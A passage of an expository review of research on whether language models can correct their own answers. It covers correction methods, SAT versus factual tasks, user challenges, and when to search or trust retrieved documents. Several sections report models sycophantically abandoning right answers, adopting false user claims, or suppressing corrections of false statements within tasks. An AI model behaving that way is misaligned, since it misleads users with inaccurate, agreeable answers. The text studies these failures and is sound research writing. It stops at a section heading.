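
#### Differences between correction methods

Results also depend on the correction method. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, averaged the results of several models on about 100 questions from each benchmark. Four of their methods used no outside information:

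| Method | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCI | −1.1 | −3.7 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +2.3 | −1.4 | +5.8 | +18.9 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +5.3 | +22.1 |
| Reflexion without tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | −18.8 | +0.7 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. Reflexion did badly partly because it was designed to work with outside tools. Without those tools, weaker models tended to get stuck on wrong answers.

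The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but they are hard to interpret. Only 18.6% of the drafts were right, which is worse than guessing among the four options. Something other than difficulty may have lowered that score, such as answers in a format the grader couldn't parse, and a second attempt could fix that without improving the scientific reasoning. On GSM8K, asking the model to reason step by step in its first answer raised the score by 5.5 points, about as much as the two best correction methods did.

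### Why checkable answers are different

Correction works much better when a model can test its answer against the question. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, show this with Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem asks for a set of true or false values that meets every one of a list of conditions. For example:

- A or B must be true.
- A must be false, or C must be true.
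- B or C must be false.

If a model makes all three variables true, the third condition fails. The model can identify which condition failed and try making B false, which satisfies all three conditions. Finding a solution to a long list of conditions can be very hard because the number of combinations doubles with each added variable, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the list once.

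The theatre's opening year has no such list of conditions, so the model can only check the year against the same memory that produced the draft.

A model can test some consequences of a remembered fact. For example, a theatre can't have opened before its architect was born, so a draft that says it did must be wrong if the model has the architect's dates right. But this check can only rule out years. Every year from 1920 to 1940 might pass it, whereas any set of values that satisfies every condition in a SAT problem is a correct solution.

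#### Repairs and harms in five models

Stav and colleagues tested five models on SAT and several other benchmarks, including the text-only, multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which requires both expert knowledge and reasoning. They reported how often correction made wrong answers right and right answers wrong, both as shares of all questions. Right answers became wrong on at most 2.1% of SAT questions and up to 13.25% of questions on the other reasoning and knowledge tests.

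These shares understate the harm when a model has few right drafts to lose. Dividing by the number of right or wrong drafts gives the actual rates:

| Model | SAT: wrong drafts repaired | SAT: right drafts harmed | HLE: wrong drafts repaired | HLE: right drafts harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
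| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 drafted answers to 200 HLE questions and got 22 right. Correction made 17 of those 22 wrong but fixed 22 of the 178 wrong drafts, so accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. Because wrong drafts outnumbered right ones by about eight to one, correction would break even if it fixed wrong drafts at about an eighth of the rate at which it made right drafts wrong.

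Haiku's revision was right 23% of the time after a right draft and 12% of the time after a wrong one. The two figures would have been about the same if Haiku had ignored its draft and guessed again, so the draft's correctness made some difference. But it would be misleading to call this successful checking, because a user who received a right answer would usually have lost it by asking for a review.

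On SAT, the models seldom abandoned a right answer, even though the prompt told them to act as a "strict, skeptical" verifier. A skeptical model that checks a correct solution against each condition finds that they all hold. On a question about an obscure fact, it may find a reason to doubt any answer.

#### How closely gains follow checkability

Stav and colleagues also studied 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easy it was to verify an answer to each kind of task and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain from correction tended to be larger for tasks with answers that were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and for tasks that required more reasoning (0.54). A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

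Accuracy rose by 12.7 points on arithmetic with times and dates and by 10.1 points on counting objects. It fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations and by 2.5 points on questions about sport. Both of these tasks depend more on taste or knowledge than on conditions stated in the question.

The ratings only partly predict the gains. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles that the judges considered fairly hard to check, while the task they rated easiest to check gained only 3.1 points. Language models supplied the ratings, so the ratings partly reflect the models' opinions of what is easy to check.

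The SAT experiment may not fully meet the requirements that Kamoi and colleagues set. Stav and colleagues first asked the model for values that satisfied every condition, but they told it to go through the conditions one at a time only in the correction prompt. If the first prompt had included that instruction, some of the gain might have appeared in the drafts. They also didn't test whether several independent attempts using the same amount of compute would have done as well. These problems cast more doubt on how much the correction step repaired than on how rarely it did harm.

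### When checking needs the same knowledge

Many questions need both remembered facts and reasoning. *MatSciBench* takes its problems from materials science textbooks. One asks for the minimum yield strength of a steel spring, given how much energy the steel must absorb and how stiff it is. The model has to recall that

*U* = *σ*²/(2*E*)

where *U* is the energy per unit volume, *σ* the yield strength and *E* the stiffness. With the textbook's numbers, the answer is 926 megapascals (MPa). A model that remembers the formula without the 2 will get 655 MPa. If it checks by putting 655 back into the same wrong formula, everything will agree. The check can find a slip in the arithmetic, but finding the error in the formula requires the knowledge that the model lacked in the first place.

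Correction lowered the accuracy of four of the five models on these problems. DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, falling from 67.0% to 62.8%, while Llama 4 Maverick gained 0.3 points. The 342 worsened answers were about 10% of the right drafts, and the 233 improved answers were about 14% of the wrong drafts. Because about two-thirds of the drafts were right, correction would have had to fix wrong drafts at twice the rate it spoiled right ones to keep accuracy from falling.

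Most of the worsened answers resulted from false reports of errors. In another 8.7%, the model changed the rounding or precision of a correct answer. It confused facts in 6.0% and invented a requirement that the problem didn't contain in 5.4%.

The successful repairs involved both knowledge and reasoning. About 29% corrected a formula, 25% a calculation, 24% a concept and 15% a misreading of the problem. Some of the missing formulas must therefore have been available on a second attempt, which is consistent with evidence that models often store facts they fail to recall the first time.

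The net loss was largest on easy questions, where the models had more right answers to lose. It was 2.6 points there, compared with 1.1 on hard questions. Letting the models write and run Python code improved the scores of four of the five models and left GPT-4.1's almost unchanged. Running code reduces arithmetic errors and doesn't depend on the model's judgement of its own work.

### Free answers and fixed options

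For purely factual questions, the effect of repeated correction also depends on whether the model writes its own answer or chooses from a list. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six small and mid-sized models the same questions in both formats and had them review their answers for up to five rounds. The tinyTruthfulQA questions cover facts that people often get wrong. The DisambiguationQA questions are about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, so the evidence is in the sentence itself.

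When the models wrote their own answers, they often changed them. Many early changes replaced a misconception with the truth, but in later rounds the models changed more right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy usually rose in the first one or two rounds and then levelled off or fell. When the models chose from fixed options, they rarely changed a right answer or corrected a wrong one.

Different prompts probably explain much of the difference between that stability and GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, which also has fixed options. Rahmani and colleagues asked the models only to review their previous responses and give a final answer, while the CommonSenseQA prompt included an instruction to find problems.

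Neither the early repairs on tinyTruthfulQA nor Gemma's net gain on TriviaQA shows that reviewing an answer can supply a fact the model lacks. A model that repeats a common myth has often also been trained on text that debunks it, so a second attempt may give the true answer.

### Do stronger models correct themselves better?

A model that makes fewer mistakes might be expected to be better at finding them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports the opposite and calls it the accuracy-correction paradox. It gave 500 of the harder GSM8K problems to three models, then asked each model to correct its own wrong answers:

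| Model | Draft accuracy | Errors repaired | Repair rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 | 16.7% (6% to 35%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 | 29.1% (22% to 37%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 | 26.8% (20% to 34%) |

The paradox depends on DeepSeek's 30 errors. If DeepSeek had repaired four more, it would have had the highest repair rate of the three models, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Each model also received only the problems it had got wrong, so the three were correcting different problems. DeepSeek's 30 were probably harder on average, so a lower repair rate wouldn't show that it was worse at correction.

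The proposed explanation is that strong models make "deeper" errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from misunderstanding the problem or faulty logic. The explanation is plausible because a model can fix a slip by redoing the calculation but may repeat a misunderstanding. However, each model classified its own errors, and nobody checked the labels.

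Hints about the location of an error reduced the repair rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8. These results conflict with the claim that such hints hurt all three models.

Up to three rounds of checking and solving again raised the repair rate to 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Claude, the two weaker models, but only to 20% for DeepSeek. The experiment included only wrong drafts, so it couldn't measure how many right answers three rounds would have spoiled. In practice, a user wouldn't have an answer key to decide which drafts to send back. The problems are also grade-school maths, so the results concern faulty reasoning, not missing facts.

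The SAT results of Stav and colleagues show the opposite pattern. Mistral Large had the lowest draft accuracy of the five models and repaired the smallest share of its errors, 50%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest draft accuracy and repaired all of its errors, though it made only seven. But on BBEH questions without fixed options, Gemini 3 Pro repaired only about 9% of its errors, the smallest share of the five models. The relation between accuracy and repair seems to depend on the task.

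#### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models already check and revise their work before answering, so a separate correction step may have less to fix. Tie and colleagues found little change in DeepSeek-V3, which they classed as a reasoning model, although QwQ, a smaller one, improved on most benchmarks. In the experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.4 points on BBEH questions without fixed options and 1.1 on multiple-choice ones.

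On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 17 wrong drafts and made 15 right ones wrong out of 161 questions, for a net gain of 1.2 points. Those 15 were more than a quarter of its right drafts. Although the model reasoned before drafting, it still could not reliably identify a right answer on review.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy in small models, with or without special training in reasoning. The length may not cause the errors, since models probably write more about questions that are hard for them.

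## Changing an answer because someone questions it

When a chatbot says that a small-town theatre opened in 1931 and the user replies "Are you sure?", the reply contains no information about the theatre. It can still be evidence of an error, because people are more likely to question an answer that looks wrong to them.

The strength of this evidence depends on how selective the user is. Let *p* be the probability that the draft is right, *c* the chance that the user challenges a right answer, and *d* the chance that the user challenges a wrong one. After a challenge,

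probability that the draft is right = *pc*/(*pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

Suppose 70% of a model's drafts are right, and a user challenges 20% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A challenged draft then has a 44% chance of being right. If the user challenges every draft, the chance stays at 70%. Experimenters usually do challenge every draft, so their challenges are not evidence that a draft is wrong, but the model has no way to distinguish them from selective challenges.

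Even a justified challenge gives a model little reason to offer a different answer. Suppose the model gives 1931 a 15% chance of being right, 1928 a 10% chance, and other years the rest. If it learned for certain that 1931 was wrong, the chance for 1928 would rise only to 10/85, or about 12%. The model has no good grounds for insisting on 1931 or for switching to 1928.

Some objections include information that can help the model correct its answer. If a user says that the year in a paragraph about the theatre is wrong, the model can re-examine that claim and delete it if it has nothing better. If the user says "It was 1934", the model may recognise a date that it couldn't recall. But if neither year is familiar, the model can judge the suggestion only by how plausible it seems and how reliable the user appears to be, so a false date may be as persuasive as a true one.

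### Bare challenges

The FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues (2023) was an early test of how models respond when a user questions an answer without giving a reason. According to the summary in *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026), a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" often made models change their answers across a range of classification tasks, and accuracy often fell. Laban and colleagues attributed this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

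Sycophancy may come partly from training on human ratings. Sharma and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, found that human raters and the automated systems that developers train to imitate them sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a right one. A model that learns from such ratings may learn to apologise and change its answer when a user objects.

Saadat and Nemzer compared two challenges on 200 maths and reasoning questions. After each draft, they sent "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table counts the answers that changed between right and wrong:

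| Model | Right drafts | "Are you sure?": harmed, repaired | "You are wrong!": harmed, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2, 7 | 14, 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72, 6 | 30, 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9, 10 | 93, 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6, 12 | 14, 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost 54% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" but only 23% after "You are wrong!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7% after the question and 71% after the contradiction. How a model responds to one challenge therefore does not reliably predict how it responds to another.

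The questions contained everything the models needed, so they could have confirmed a right answer by working through the problem again. Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and corrected 7 of its 31 wrong ones. Llama 4 Scout also had more right answers after both challenges, but it started with 127 wrong answers and only 73 right ones, so it had more room to improve than to get worse.

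The researchers graded each answer only as right or wrong, so the harmed column may include cases where the model withdrew its answer without giving a new one. Their overall robustness score also doesn't show the direction of the changes, because it gives one point whether a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong answer becomes right. The score is therefore just the average of accuracy before and after the challenge.

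### Feedback that identifies the problem

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much the content of a complaint matters. They had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, mainly about programming, maths and logic. The model also wrote three levels of feedback for each error. The first said only that the answer was wrong, the second identified the problem, and the third explained how to fix it.

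Gemini 3 Flash removed 86.3% of the planted errors when asked to improve an answer without feedback, and 95.6% when told the fix. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 49.2% to 80.8%. The researchers tested the two weaker levels on about 100 answers for each kind of error, with these results for Gemini:

| Planted error | No feedback | Told only that it is wrong | Told what the problem is |
|---|---|---|---|
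| Cause and effect reversed | 84.8% | 79.6% | 91.1% |
| Essential detail removed | 84.0% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Name, number or similar item swapped | 75.0% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Logic reversed | 83.3% | 89.4% | 93.5% |
| Average | 81.7% | 84.9% | 90.9% |

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong helped on average, but it did worse than no feedback when the model had reversed cause and effect. That difference was about five answers in a hundred, so it could be due to chance. Feedback that identified the problem helped with every kind of error.

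Every draft in this test contained an error, so the complaint was always justified. The test therefore couldn't measure how many right answers the same complaint would turn wrong, which was the main harm "You are wrong!" did to Claude's answers. Gemini could also correct most of the errors without feedback, so it usually had the knowledge it needed.

Some feedback supplied something the models lacked. In 205 cases, Gemini removed the error only when told the fix. A stronger model that compared the corrected and uncorrected answers preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that user feedback can contain information that isn't in a model's parameters. But the stronger model also favoured stylistic improvements, so its choices may partly reflect style.

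### When someone proposes another answer

A model can weigh a proposed answer properly if it knows how reliable the source is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave a model this information while asking it about the latitudes of cities. The model first chose between two latitudes, then received advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and then made a final choice. The advice agreed with the first choice, opposed it or was blank.

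Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. If the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy agrees, its confidence should rise to 90%. If the adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should still keep its answer. With two options, the model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. A model that is barely above 50% confident therefore has little reason to resist even a mediocre adviser, while one that knows the answer well should resist most advisers.

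The models departed from this rule in two ways. First, they were biased towards their earlier answer when the prompt showed it. Gemma 3 12B changed its choice in 13.1% of trials when the prompt showed its first answer and in 32.5% when "xx" replaced it. When the answer was shown, the model switched only if the advice opposed it, so it must have switched in about 39% of the trials with opposing advice.

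The second departure was that the models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues report both tendencies in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and argue that together they explain why a model can hold too firmly to its draft and then change it too readily when criticized. Part of the second tendency might be reasonable, though. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the adviser had been trained on the same data. The two models might therefore share mistakes, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence than the researchers assumed in their calculation.

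#### False proposals about known facts

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (*Knowledge After Collapse*, 2026) tested whether models keep facts they can reliably produce. They counted a fact only if the model answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then proposed a plausible false answer in up to four messages, first contradicting the model, then asserting the false answer confidently, then insisting on it, and finally appealing to an authority.

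Eight small models, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, adopted the false answer for 52% to 96% of these facts. The rate was lower for larger Qwen models, falling from 90% for the 2-billion-parameter version to 55% for the 9-billion one. It also depended on how the contradiction was worded. When the researchers replaced their standard one-message contradiction with twelve alternatives, the average adoption rate fell by 13 to 29 percentage points in the three models they tested.

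The models retained the facts even after changing their answers. When asked again in a new conversation, they answered correctly in 79% to 98% of cases. Llama 3.2 3B often kept the false answer while the old conversation remained in its input. In a controlled test of 46 such cases, it gave the right answer 16 times with the full conversation in its input, and 42 times when the researchers replaced that conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement.

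Evidence didn't reliably stop the models from accepting a false proposal. In 115 cases where three of the models had adopted a false answer, a true correction without evidence restored the right answer 108 times. When the user instead made a false claim and supplied a verified passage that contradicted it, the models answered correctly only 24 times. The researchers selected these cases because the models had given in before, so the numbers probably exaggerate how often models follow a claim against the evidence. Even so, a model can return to the right answer when a user proposes it, without checking that the proposal is true.

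#### Are unknown facts easier to give up?

None of these experiments directly compares flip rates on known and unknown facts. Dutta and colleagues left out facts that their models couldn't reliably produce, while Saadat and Nemzer used maths and reasoning questions. The results show that knowing a fact can do little to stop a model from changing its answer, at least when the model is small and the pressure is repeated. Llama 3.2 3B changed its answer on 96% of the facts it knew, so its rate for unknown facts could be at most four percentage points higher.

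A direct comparison would sort questions by how reliably the model answers them, as Gekhman and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiment, and then challenge every answer in the same way. It would also have to count how often the model replaces its answer with a made-up one, which the grading in *Certainty robustness* doesn't do.

### Standing firm without ignoring evidence

Developers can train a model to keep its answer when a user disagrees, but the training may also make it ignore good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the two effects separately:

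unsupported yielding = right drafts that become wrong under pressure/all right drafts

rational updating = wrong drafts that become right after evidence/all wrong drafts

The first is a harm rate and should be low, and the second is a repair rate and should be high. To apply pressure, the researchers wrote "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer and "Are you sure?" This is a false proposal, so the yielding rates don't show how the models would respond to a bare challenge. For evidence, they supplied a note supporting the right answer, either as a reference or as something the user thinks. The table averages results from four datasets covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and maths:

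| Model | Yielding under pressure | Updating from a reference note | Updating from the same note as the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models changed their answers less often when the note appeared as the user's opinion, so they weren't simply deferring to the user. If they had been, they would have changed their answers at least as often in that case.

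Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. One set of pairs rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, and another rewarded correcting a wrong answer after evidence. After training on the first set, Llama 3.1 yielded 32.9 percentage points less often on the fact-checking dataset, but it also updated its answers from reference notes 53.7 points less often. After training on the second set, it updated its answers 15.0 points more often on the maths dataset and yielded 11.7 points more often.

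The trade-off was common but not universal. Training against pressure reduced yielding on every dataset for three of the models, and in 9 of those 12 cases it also reduced at least one measure of updating. Some of these losses were small, one of them only 1.2 points. On obscure facts, the same training cut Llama 3.1's yielding by 41.9 points and improved its updating by about 10 points. Qwen3, which had yielded least before the training, yielded more on all four datasets afterward.

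Training on both sets together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset it didn't improve both abilities. The researchers suggest that yielding and updating share internal mechanisms. On the misconceptions dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential neurons for one behaviour were also among the top 50 for the other. However, some of these shared neurons may respond to any follow-up message, because the researchers found both groups of neurons by comparing a conversation that had a second message with one that didn't.

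A rule outside the model can create the same trade-off. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy that started two fresh conversations whenever a model reversed its answer. If the two new answers matched, the policy returned that answer; otherwise it abstained. The policy reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none, but in a separate test of genuine corrections, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none. The fresh conversations removed both the misleading pressure and the information the model needed to correct itself.

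### Recognising an error without correcting it

A model can also fail to correct an error when it has the knowledge to do so. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this correction suppression in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. They presented eight models with 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine tasks. For example, a user might ask for a short newsletter item based on the claim, in a set format and without extra commentary.

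The suppression rate is the share of claims that a model corrected when given them alone but accepted as part of a task. It ranged from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1, and was above 80% for four of the eight models. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they were presented alone, but only 10.0% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had abandoned most of its right answers when told "You are wrong!", had a suppression rate of 31%.

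These rates probably overstate how often models would fail on a single ordinary request. The researchers tried up to ten tasks per claim and included instructions that discouraged unrequested comments, so models left some claims uncorrected because they were following those instructions. Even so, the models had just corrected the same claims, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the failures.

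Chen and colleagues compared how Qwen3.5-9B processed 134 false claims that it corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they were part of a task. The model gave the words in these claims about the same probability in both settings, which is weak evidence that it recognised the errors, because a word can be improbable without being false. In a more direct test, the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in the direction associated with correcting, which raised its correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. The push contained no facts about the claims, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed, though the push might also make it object to true claims.

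These claims came from users, and a model may treat its own draft differently. But the result shows that a model that repeats a false statement in a revision may still have the knowledge to reject it. Asking directly whether the statement is true may prompt a correction when asking for the draft to be reformatted or shortened does not.

Models also vary in how clearly they correct a claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages by placing false statements in requests for study resources or academic papers. About 65% of the replies contained some disagreement, and 29% of all replies mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, often putting the affirmation first. An experiment with 300 people indicated that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct a reader's false belief, even though they contain the correction.

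## Deciding when to search and weighing documents against memory

If a model never learned when the small-town theatre opened, a page from a local newspaper might supply the year. To use retrieval well, the model has to judge whether it needs a document and, once it has one, whether to believe the document over its memory. Both judgements depend on how well the model recognises the limits of its knowledge. If it wrongly trusts its memory, it won't search, and if it can't tell a firm memory from a guess, it has no good basis for rejecting a false page.

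Early retrieval systems ran one search for every question and put the results in the prompt. In many newer systems the model itself decides when to search, often several times per question. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a loop in which the model chooses at each step whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop. A mistake early in the loop can affect everything after it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) points out, for example, that if the model settles on the wrong person, its later searches may produce a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

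### Rare facts and well-known ones

Retrieval helps most with subjects that few people read about. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a test of about 14,000 questions on facts such as who directed a film or where a person was born. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, then tested ten models with and without the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search.

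A GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters correctly answered 15% of the questions about the 4,000 least popular subjects from memory, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19%. Greater size mainly helped models remember facts about popular subjects. With retrieval, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on the least popular subjects than GPT-3 did from memory.

Retrieval turned GPT-3's answers from wrong to right on 17% of all questions, but from right to wrong on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval repaired, but for only 14% of those it harmed. If the answers from memory count as drafts, retrieval repaired 26% of the wrong drafts (the repair rate) and harmed 29% of the right ones (the harm rate). Accuracy still rose from 34% to 41% because most of the drafts were wrong. At these rates, retrieval would lower the accuracy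 of any model that got more than 47% right from memory.

#### A rule based on popularity

Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed searching only for less popular subjects. Their method, Adaptive Retrieval, works as follows:

1. Collect practice questions with known answers. Record each question's type, such as "director" or "place of birth", and its subject's page views.
2. Have the model answer every question twice, once from memory and once with a retrieved paragraph.
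3. For each type of question, try different page-view thresholds. Score a threshold by taking the answers with retrieval for subjects below it and the answers from memory for the rest. Keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.
4. For a new question, compare the subject's page views with the threshold for that type. Search if they are lower, and otherwise answer from memory.

Suppose the threshold for film directors is 2,000 views a month. The system would search for the director of a film with 300 views, but rely on memory for one with 50,000.

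The best version of Adaptive Retrieval combined retrieved paragraphs with background passages that GPT-3 wrote. It reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all questions alike. Adaptive Retrieval could also halve the cost of using GPT-3. Smaller models gained little, because they recalled facts so poorly that the rule triggered a search almost every time.

This rule doesn't use the model's confidence, so overconfidence can't affect it. But popularity is only a rough guide to what a model knows, because the facts about even a famous subject can change after the training data ends. The PopQA questions also came from templates with the subject and type labelled, and a user's question doesn't have those labels.

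### Can a model tell when it needs to search?

The alternative is to let the model decide whether to search. In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked five models whether they could answer a question and, after they had answered, whether the answer was correct. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, GPT-4 declined 15% of the questions beforehand, but only 35% of its answers were right. ChatGPT declined 57%. When made to answer those questions anyway, it got 26% right, compared with 43% of the questions it had accepted. Grading required an exact match with the reference answer, so these scores probably understate both models' knowledge somewhat.

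Ren and colleagues then used ChatGPT's advance judgement to decide when it would answer with documents. ChatGPT did worse this way than when it always used them. It did better only when it could see the documents while judging. Judging this way can keep unhelpful documents out of an answer, but it doesn't reduce the number of searches, because the system has to search first.

#### What overconfidence costs

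*When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) measured how many useful searches a model misses because of overconfidence. GPT-4 answered 500 Natural Questions items from memory, stated whether it was certain, and received a document only when it wasn't. Its answers from memory were wrong on 40.8% of the questions, including 10.8% where it said it was uncertain. About three-quarters of its errors therefore never triggered a search.

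The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. One warned the model that it would be punished for calling a wrong answer certain, and the other asked it to explain its answer:

| Prompt | Questions searched | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with a realistic search | Accuracy with documents known to contain the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.6% | 59.2% | 62.2% | 67.6% |
| Warning | 21.0% | 53.8% | 62.4% | 68.0% |
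| Explanation | 20.8% | 66.6% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| Both | 33.2% | 65.0% | 67.6% | 76.4% |
| Always search | 100% | 59.2% | 69.8% | 86.6% |

With the explanation prompt, GPT-4 searched for only a fifth of the questions, yet its accuracy came within a point of what it achieved by always searching. Explaining had already raised its accuracy from memory by 7.4 points, so most of this gain had little to do with choosing better when to search. The comparison favours searching, because the researchers chose questions for which a document with the answer existed.

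Poor search results reverse the advantage. When Ni and colleagues used a keyword search whose top document contained the answer only 26% of the time, always searching cut ChatGPT's accuracy from 46.8% to 22.8%. Searching only when ChatGPT was uncertain cut accuracy to 44.8%.

Making a model express more uncertainty doesn't necessarily make that uncertainty more useful for deciding when to search. When a prompt challenged ChatGPT's answers, the share of questions it expressed uncertainty about rose from 29% to 89%. This included about 96% of the questions it had answered correctly. A system that searched whenever ChatGPT was uncertain would have searched for almost every question.

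### Searching when there is nothing to find

Overconfidence made these older models search too little. Models with their own search tools can also search too much. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied searches that don't improve the response, either because the model already has the answer or because no answer exists. They tested nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 1,188 questions. Half were answerable. The rest asked about things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

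Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, average correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, although the nine models' individual scores before search average 53.6%, not the published 54.7%. Much of the decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points, and Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search.

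More searching brought diminishing returns. As Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, the first search gave the largest improvement in accuracy, which levelled off after about seven. Correct abstention kept falling. To measure the expense, they calculated

cost per correct response = Σ(*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*)/number of correct responses

where *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches. An appropriate abstention counts as a correct response. When o4-mini reasoned at high instead of low effort, this cost nearly tripled, while accuracy rose by half a point and correct abstention fell by 1.2 points.

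Models can also make unnecessary tool calls on questions that have answers. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that models can overuse tools that are relevant to the task, and evaluates each call by whether it is needed, useful and within the available resources.

When Xie and colleagues told six of the models that declining was acceptable, correct abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Showing the models examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention further, to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. The models could therefore recognise more unanswerable questions than their default behaviour suggested, although some of the gain may have come from being more willing to decline any question.

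### When memory and a document disagree

A model that has searched may find that a document contradicts what it remembers. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The best response depends on whether each source is right:

| Memory | Document | Best response | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the answer | Other details in the document distract the model |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the remembered answer | A false answer replaces a true one |
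| Wrong | Right | Follow the document | The model keeps its error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Abstain or search again | The model chooses between two false answers, or treats their agreement as confirmation |

If a model remembers 1931 and the page gives 1934, it can't tell from the conflict alone which year is right. To choose well, it has to estimate how reliable its memory and the page are.

Let *m* be the chance that the memory is right and *q* the chance that the document is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. If exactly one of them is right,

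probability that it is the document = *q*(1 − *m*)/(*q*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *q*))

As with advice from another model, when a document and the model's memory disagree, the model should trust the document if its chance of being right, *q*, is greater than memory's, *m*. For an obscure theatre, *m* might be 0.1 and *q* 0.6, so the document is right in 93% of such disagreements. For the capital of France, *m* might be 0.99. The model should then trust its memory even over a website that is right 90% of the time, because the website has only about an 8% chance of being right when the two disagree. A model that can't tell which of these questions it knows better has to apply the same policy to both.

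The errors may not be independent, for example if the model learned a false year from the same website that the search returns.

#### How often a false document wins

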